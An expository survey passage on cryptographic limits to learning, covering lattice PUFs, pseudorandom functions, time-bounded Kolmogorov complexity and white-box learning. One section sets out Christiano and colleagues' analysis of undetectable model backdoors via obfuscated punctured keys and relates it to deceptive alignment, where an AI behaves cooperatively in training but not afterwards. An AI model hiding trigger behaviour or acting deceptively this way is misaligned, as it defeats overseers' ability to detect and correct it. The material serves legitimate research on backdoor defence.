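*Lattice PUF* (Wang, Xi and Orshansky, 2019) describes a physically unclonable function based on LWE. The chip derives a secret s from its manufacturing variations and treats each challenge as an encrypted bit, made up of a list of numbers a and a number c. It computes c − ⟨a,s⟩ modulo q and responds with 0 if the result is near 0, or 1 if it is near q/2. For example, if q = 17, s = (3, 5), a = (2, 9) and c = 9, then ⟨a,s⟩ = 51, which is 0 modulo 17. The result is 9, which is near 17/2, so the chip responds with 1.

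An attacker who could learn to predict the responses could also decrypt, which would break the encryption scheme. The designers estimate that this takes $2^{128}$ operations, using an estimator that considers only known attacks. They also tried support vector machines, logistic regression and deep networks, all of which still had an error above 49.76% after a million challenge-response pairs. The link to LWE is much stronger evidence of security than these failed attacks, which would be weak evidence on their own, as failed attacks were for arbiter chips.

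The protection needs a modest amount of hardware. On a programmable chip, the PUF logic took 45 slices (small blocks of circuitry), and the circuit that corrects errors in the secret took 233. The error correction is necessary because a single wrong number in s would corrupt about half the responses when q is large. *A Provably Secure Strong PUF based on LWE* (Xi, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a version that responds 148 times faster but uses ten times as much hardware for the PUF itself.

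The argument from LWE assumes that the attacker sees random challenges. An attacker who could choose both a and c could remove the noise. In the example, with a = (4, 7) and c running from 0 to 16, the chip responds with 1 exactly when c is between 1 and 8. The response becomes 1 when c − ⟨a,s⟩ reaches 5, which happens at c = 1, so ⟨a,s⟩ is 1 − 5 = −4, or 13 modulo 17. Repeating this with a = (2, 9) gives a second exact equation, and solving the two gives s = (3, 5). A lattice PUF therefore needs an interface that prevents the attacker from choosing challenges freely.

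## What rules out every efficient learner

The security argument for the lattice PUF is that anyone who learns to predict the chip can also decrypt, and this covers learners its designers never tried. Representation-independent hardness results generally work the same way, by turning any successful learner into a program for a task that cryptographers believe is infeasible. The simplest starts from a pseudorandom function.

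### Predicting a pseudorandom function

A pseudorandom function is a family of functions $f_u$, one for each key u. Someone who has the key can compute $f_u(x)$ quickly. Without it, no efficient program can tell the function from a table filled in by coin tosses. To make this exact, let a program D, called a distinguisher, query an unknown function and then output 0 or 1. The unknown function is either $f_u$ with a random n-bit key or a function R drawn uniformly from all functions on the same inputs. The family is pseudorandom if, for every D that runs in time polynomial in n, the difference

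$$\big|\Pr[D^{f_u}=1]-\Pr[D^{R}=1]\big|$$

shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² and every other inverse polynomial as n grows.

Now suppose someone has an efficient learner that sees random examples of $f_u$ and predicts its output on a new random input with 51% accuracy. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, show how to make a distinguisher out of it:

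1. Draw a random input x′, query the unknown function on it and keep the answer b.
2. Draw more random inputs, query the function on each, and give the learner the results as labeled examples.
3. Ask the learner to predict the output on x′. Output 1 if the prediction equals b, and 0 otherwise.

If the unknown function is $f_u$, the learner works as assumed, so the distinguisher outputs 1 with probability 0.51. If the function is random, b is a coin toss, and the examples give no information about it unless x′ is among them. With 128-bit inputs and a trillion examples, the chance of that is about $2^{-88}$, so the distinguisher outputs 1 with probability almost exactly 0.5. Testing the learner on 100,000 new inputs makes the one-point difference obvious, because luck would typically move the score by only about 0.16 percentage points. Therefore $f_u$ is not pseudorandom.

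The distinguisher uses only the learner's predictions, so the argument applies equally to formulas, neural networks and any other representation that is quick to evaluate. Membership queries don't help the learner, because the distinguisher can answer them by querying the unknown function.

Such a function can have a very short description. Everything except the key is public, and the key can be 128 bits long, the same length as the parity mask that Gaussian elimination recovers from 138 examples. If wrong keys agree with the right one on about half of all inputs, 138 examples almost certainly determine the key too. Elimination finds the parity mask quickly, but for AES with all but one output bit discarded, nobody knows a method much faster than trying $2^{128}$ keys. The two secrets have the same length and need the same amount of data, and differ only in the computation needed to find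 them.

### Cube roots

Servedio credits the first results of this kind to Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant, in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*. Pitt and Valiant's earlier theorem about three-term formulas did not rule out a learner that gives its answer in clauses. Kearns and Valiant proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that Boolean formulas in general cannot be learned efficiently, whatever representation the learner uses for its answer.

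One of the assumptions concerns cube roots modulo N, where N is the product of two large primes. Cubing a number modulo N is easy, but nobody knows an efficient way to undo it without the two primes. With N = 33 and x = 7, for example, x³ is 343, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 33. Someone who knows that 33 = 3 × 11 can work out that raising to the seventh power reverses the cubing, and $13^7$ leaves a remainder of 7.

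Suppose the secret function takes y and outputs one particular bit of its cube root. There is one such function for each bit, and an attacker who could learn them all could assemble the whole root. The owner's examples don't help, because the attacker can make unlimited examples by choosing x, cubing it to get y, and reading off the bit of x. An efficient learner for these functions would therefore give an efficient way to compute cube roots without any data from the owner.

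To show that formulas can compute these functions, Kearns and Valiant included y², y⁴, y⁸ and so on, all modulo N, in the input. A shallow circuit can then multiply the right powers together, and one can rewrite that circuit as a formula of reasonable size.

### When complexity is hard to measure

Relying on AES or cube roots means guessing that a particular problem is hard. *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Liu and Pass, 2020) gives a general condition, involving description length, that is equivalent to the existence of one-way functions. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert on average, and they exist if and only if pseudorandom functions do.

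Ordinary Kolmogorov complexity does not depend on how long a program runs. The time-bounded version $K^t(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs the n-bit string x within t(n) steps. A computer can find this length by trying all short programs, but that takes exponential time. Liu and Pass prove that one-way functions exist exactly when $K^t$ is mildly hard to compute on average. "Mildly hard" means that for some polynomial p, every efficient algorithm gives the wrong value for at least a fraction 1/p(n) of n-bit strings, for all sufficiently large n. The result holds for every polynomial t(n) ≥ (1+ε)n with ε > 0.

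One direction of the proof builds a one-way function from the difficulty of computing $K^t$. The function takes a number ℓ and a string of bits, runs the first ℓ bits as a program for t(n) steps, and outputs ℓ together with the program's output. To invert it on (ℓ, x), an attacker must find an ℓ-bit program that produces x within t(n) steps. An attacker who could do this could compute $K^t(x)$ by trying every ℓ and taking the smallest that works. Every n-bit string has a program only slightly longer than itself, so each one appears in the function's output with probability at least about $2^{-n}/n$. An attacker who rarely fails on the function's outputs therefore also rarely fails on random strings.

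The other direction uses a cryptographic pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a longer string. Each output has a short description, made up of the seed and the generator's code, while almost no random strings have one. An algorithm that computed $K^t$ for every string could tell the outputs from random strings. An algorithm that is right only for most strings might be wrong about all the outputs, because they are normally very rare. Liu and Pass therefore use a generator that adds only a few bits and preserves nearly all of the seed's randomness, which makes its outputs too common for the algorithm to be wrong about all of them.

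The theorem shows that complexity is hard to measure. It does not imply that complex objects are safe, so it does not support security through complexity. The generator's outputs have low complexity and are safe because nobody can efficiently recognize this. A reliable way for a defender to compute $K^t$ would break every pseudorandom generator, and one-way functions would not exist.

Testing such a measure on random data is also misleading. Nearly every 1,000-bit string has a complexity close to 1,000 bits, so a program that always outputs "1,000" is right to within 20 bits for all but about one string in a million. Liu and Pass show that any efficient algorithm that does even slightly better than this program could break one-way functions.

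### Long secrets without one-way functions

If one-way functions don't exist, a defender can't rely on pseudorandom functions, and Avrim Blum, Merrick Furst, Kearns and Richard Lipton showed in 1993 that a long description wouldn't protect the secret either. Goldberg and colleagues explain their argument. Without one-way functions, every candidate pseudorandom generator is distinguishable from random. The argument converts the distinguisher into a program that predicts the next bit, and then into a learner. For any efficient procedure that draws secret functions and any efficient procedure that draws inputs, this gives an efficient learner that predicts the function on average. The learner may fail on rare secrets, but a vendor has to generate keys or programs with an ordinary computer, so the vendor's secrets come from an efficient procedure of this kind.

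A similar result holds for sequences. In universal extrapolation, a program receives the beginning of a sequence from an efficient random process and must continue it with the right probabilities. According to Liu and Pass, Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin proved in 1990 that this task is infeasible exactly when one-way functions exist. Shuichi Hirahara and Mikito Nanashima later showed that if one-way functions don't exist, a learner can predict such sequences on average without knowing the process that produced them.

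A newer theorem in the survey by Goldberg and colleagues covers every process with a given running time, but it needs a stronger assumption than the absence of one-way functions. There must be an efficient algorithm A that estimates the complexity of every string x, with high probability, so that

$$K(x) \le A(x) \le K^t(x) + O(\log |x|)$$

where |x| is the length of x. If the process has an s-bit program and outputs blocks of n bits, the learner needs about

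$$m \ge n^2 \cdot s \cdot \varepsilon^{-6} \cdot \delta^{-5}$$

blocks, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. At a random position in the sequence, its prediction then has nearly the right probabilities (to within ε) with probability at least 1 − δ. The exponents make this bound enormous in practice, and Goldberg and colleagues list improving it as an open problem. But m grows only in proportion to s, so a program ten times as long requires about ten times as many observations.

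A defence that relies only on length therefore gains little, whether or not one-way functions exist. If they do, a short random key can protect against every efficient learner. If they don't, extra length increases the attacker's work on a typical secret only polynomially.

Tests for complexity can also lead directly to attacks. Researchers proved in the 1980s that constant-depth circuits, even with parity gates, can't compute certain functions, and their proofs contained a test that separates the circuits' output tables from random ones. Goldberg and colleagues describe how Marco Carmosino, Impagliazzo, Valentine Kabanets and Antonina Kolokolova turned this test into a learner in 2016. The learner makes membership queries and runs in slightly more than polynomial time, and its technique is still the only one known for learning this class of circuits.

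### Seeing how the examples are made

An attacker sometimes also has the program that produces the labeled examples. Liu, Mazor and Pass call this white-box learning in *On White-Box Learning and Public-Key Encryption*. The learner receives the code of a sampler whose labels almost always agree with some small circuit, and must output a circuit that is right at least two-thirds of the time. Learning with errors can be put in this form, with a noisy linear function as the target.

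Public-key encryption is an example. Suppose Alice publishes a program that picks x and cubes it modulo 33. Bob runs it, gets x = 7 and y = 13, and sends Alice 13. She knows the factors of 33, so she can recover 7, and they now share a secret number. An eavesdropper has the program and the 13. A learner that could find Alice's method from the program alone would let the eavesdropper recover the 7 as well.

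Liu and colleagues prove that public-key encryption exists exactly when no efficient algorithm solves the white-box problem on all "computationally shallow" instances. An instance is shallow if, for the sampler and its solution taken together, $K^t$ exceeds $K$ by at most 2 log n bits. This excludes contrived pairs whose only short programs are very slow. If the learner can run the sampler but not read it, the same problem is hard exactly when one-way functions exist.

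An owner who publishes the sampler therefore relies on a stronger assumption than one who publishes only examples. Public-key encryption implies one-way functions, but nobody knows whether the reverse is true. The sampler's code gives the attacker a different method: find random choices that would make the sampler produce a given input, then run it with those choices to read off the label. Goldberg and colleagues show that this attack is efficient if there are no one-way functions of a broader type, whose definition may depend on an extra public string.

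A defender also can't prevent learning just by making inputs depend on each other, even though PAC theory assumes independent inputs. *Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) shows this for inputs from any unknown process that a computer can simulate within a given polynomial time limit, with labels from a function fixed in advance. For any class of functions with bounded Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a single algorithm's fraction of mistakes approaches zero on every such process, at a rate that depends on the process's time-bounded complexity.

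The algorithm relies on a subroutine that finds a function in the class that fits the data. A class of pseudorandom functions with 128-bit keys is small by this measure. Its dimension is at most 128, because $2^{128}$ functions can't label 129 inputs in all $2^{129}$ ways. But the subroutine would have to find a key that fits the data, or at least one that predicts equally well, and no efficient program can do this if the functions are pseudorandom.

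### Hidden behaviour in a trained model

The same theory applies when the secret is inside a model that the defender already has. A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on a particular input, called the trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, describe the problem as a game:

1. The attacker knows the defender's method and chooses a distribution of inputs and a function f from a given class.
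2. Chance draws the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a function f* from the same class that differs from f on x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and must say which.

The defender sees the function's complete description and can also sample its behaviour. The trigger x* must be random and chosen after f. Otherwise the attacker could start from a function with an unusual value at x* and "insert" the backdoor by removing that value. The original and altered functions would then be interchangeable.

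With unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

where d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of the class and Θ hides constant factors. The method is to learn the function again from a small sample of its own outputs, predict the value at the given input, and repeat this many times with new samples. If most of the predictions disagree with the function's actual value, the defender reports a backdoor. With d = 100 and ε equal to one in a million, the proof uses samples of about 200,000 inputs. Each has at most a 20% chance of including an input where f and f* differ, and with enough repetitions the defender is wrong about 0.15% of the time.

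This method takes exponential time in general, but an efficient PAC learner can replace the slow step, so every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable. The converse is false, at least if programs can read a shared random table. Random functions from such a table are unlearnable, but any two of them differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find an f* close enough to f.

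If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation both exist, there is no efficient defence for general circuits of polynomial size. An indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites programs so that if two programs are equally long and behave identically, no efficient test can distinguish their rewritten versions. The attacker uses an obfuscated pseudorandom function as f. To make f*, the attacker replaces the function's key with a "punctured" key, which can be used to compute the function everywhere except at x*. The attacker then writes the wrong output for x* into the code and obfuscates the result.

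The argument uses a third program that contains the punctured key and the correct output for x*. This program behaves exactly like f, so the obfuscator hides the difference between them. Changing the stored output to the wrong one gives f*. The defender can't notice this change either, because the correct output looks like a random bit to anyone with only the punctured key. Even with the whole program and the trigger, the defender can't do noticeably better than guess whether the program is f or f*. The assumptions are strong, but unlike the defences for MBA-obfuscated code, this one doesn't depend on particular attacks having failed.

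Decision trees are much easier to defend when inputs are uniformly random. A decision tree tests one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. The defender only has to check the depth of the leaf that the given input reaches. Suppose the trigger x* reaches a leaf at depth a in f and at depth b in f*. The two trees then disagree on every input that follows both paths. These inputs make up at least a fraction $2^{-(a+b)}$ of all inputs, so a backdoor requires $2^{-(a+b)} \le \varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 2^{-50}$, a + b must be at least 50. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input reaches depth 25 or more with probability at most $1000/2^{25}$, or about 0.00003. The trigger was random when the attacker received it, so a is almost certainly below 25, which puts b above 25. The defender can therefore catch nearly every backdoor by rejecting any input that reaches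 depth 25. This check takes one evaluation of the tree, which is faster than any learner could be.

This defence depends on how the function is written, so it can fail when the same function is written differently. Christiano and colleagues give an example by Thomas Read of a formula whose backdoor is active on one input. In its plain form, the formula contains an AND of n − 1 bits, which looks suspicious because it is almost never true on random inputs. Read rewrote the formula, without changing the function, so that every gate receives every combination of inputs at least one-eighth of the time. A defender who looks for rarely used parts then finds none.

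Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves cooperatively in training but not when it detects that training is over. They point out that the analogy is imperfect because nobody draws the trigger at random in deceptive alignment. Relearning the model's behaviour may also reproduce the problem if a similar learning process caused it. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated construction, though a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense. A real defender may also have training records, which the game doesn't provide. In the construction for circuits, the original key alone would expose the trigger.

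### Attackers that write their own programs

An attacker can also have an AI agent choose the representation by writing analysis programs, running them on the data and revising them. A network with a fixed design finds a helpful representation, such as the parity features for arbiter chains, only if its inductive bias favours that representation. An agent can instead write a short piece of code that converts the data to that representation, then use any standard method on the result.

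If a change of features takes 2,000 bits of code, it lengthens the description by that amount and adds about 139,000 examples to the Occam bound at 1% error. The increase is much smaller if the agent already knows the technique from published work. Agents therefore let an attacker try a wider range of description languages with little effort, so a list of standard learners that failed is weaker evidence of security against such an attacker. Experiments are needed to show how often agents will find a representation that specialists have missed.

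The argument about pseudorandom functions also applies to agents. An agent, the programs it writes and the tests it runs together form one algorithm. If the total work is feasible, that algorithm is an efficient learner, and it can't predict a pseudorandom function better than chance. An agent that learned to predict AES would show that AES is not pseudorandom. Goldberg and colleagues note that the learning algorithms used in practice are not known to break standard cryptographic assumptions. The success of these algorithms on other tasks doesn't contradict the theory, which concerns learning arbitrary circuits.

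### What the guarantees assume

All of these guarantees are conditional, because nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. The case for AES, like the case for many PUFs, therefore rests on failed attacks. But cryptanalysts attacked AES with any method they could think of, and the reduction extends that evidence to every learner. The definitions also describe what happens as n grows, so they don't specify how much work it takes to break a 128-bit key. Estimates for particular key lengths come from the best known attacks.

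A new kind of computer can change which tasks are efficient. Shor's algorithm factors large numbers in polynomial time on a quantum computer. An attacker who has factored N can easily calculate the exponent that reverses cubing, and can then evaluate the secret function exactly on an ordinary computer. The function's description is no shorter, but finding it takes less work. Liu, Mazor and Pass note that the other main foundations for public-key encryption, from codes, lattices and noisy linear algebra, can all be seen as versions of solving noisy linear equations, so a single new method might affect several of them. Quantum computers are a smaller threat to ciphers like AES. Grover's quantum search would reduce $2^{128}$ trials to about $2^{64}$ steps, but a 256-bit key would restore the margin.

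The definition of a pseudorandom function also assumes that the attacker sees only the answers to queries. A chip that computes such a function correctly may still reveal its key through power consumption or timing, just as unstable responses revealed the separate chains of an XOR arbiter PUF. The proof also assumes a random key. If the owner picks the key from a list of a million passwords, an attacker needs at most a million trials to find it.
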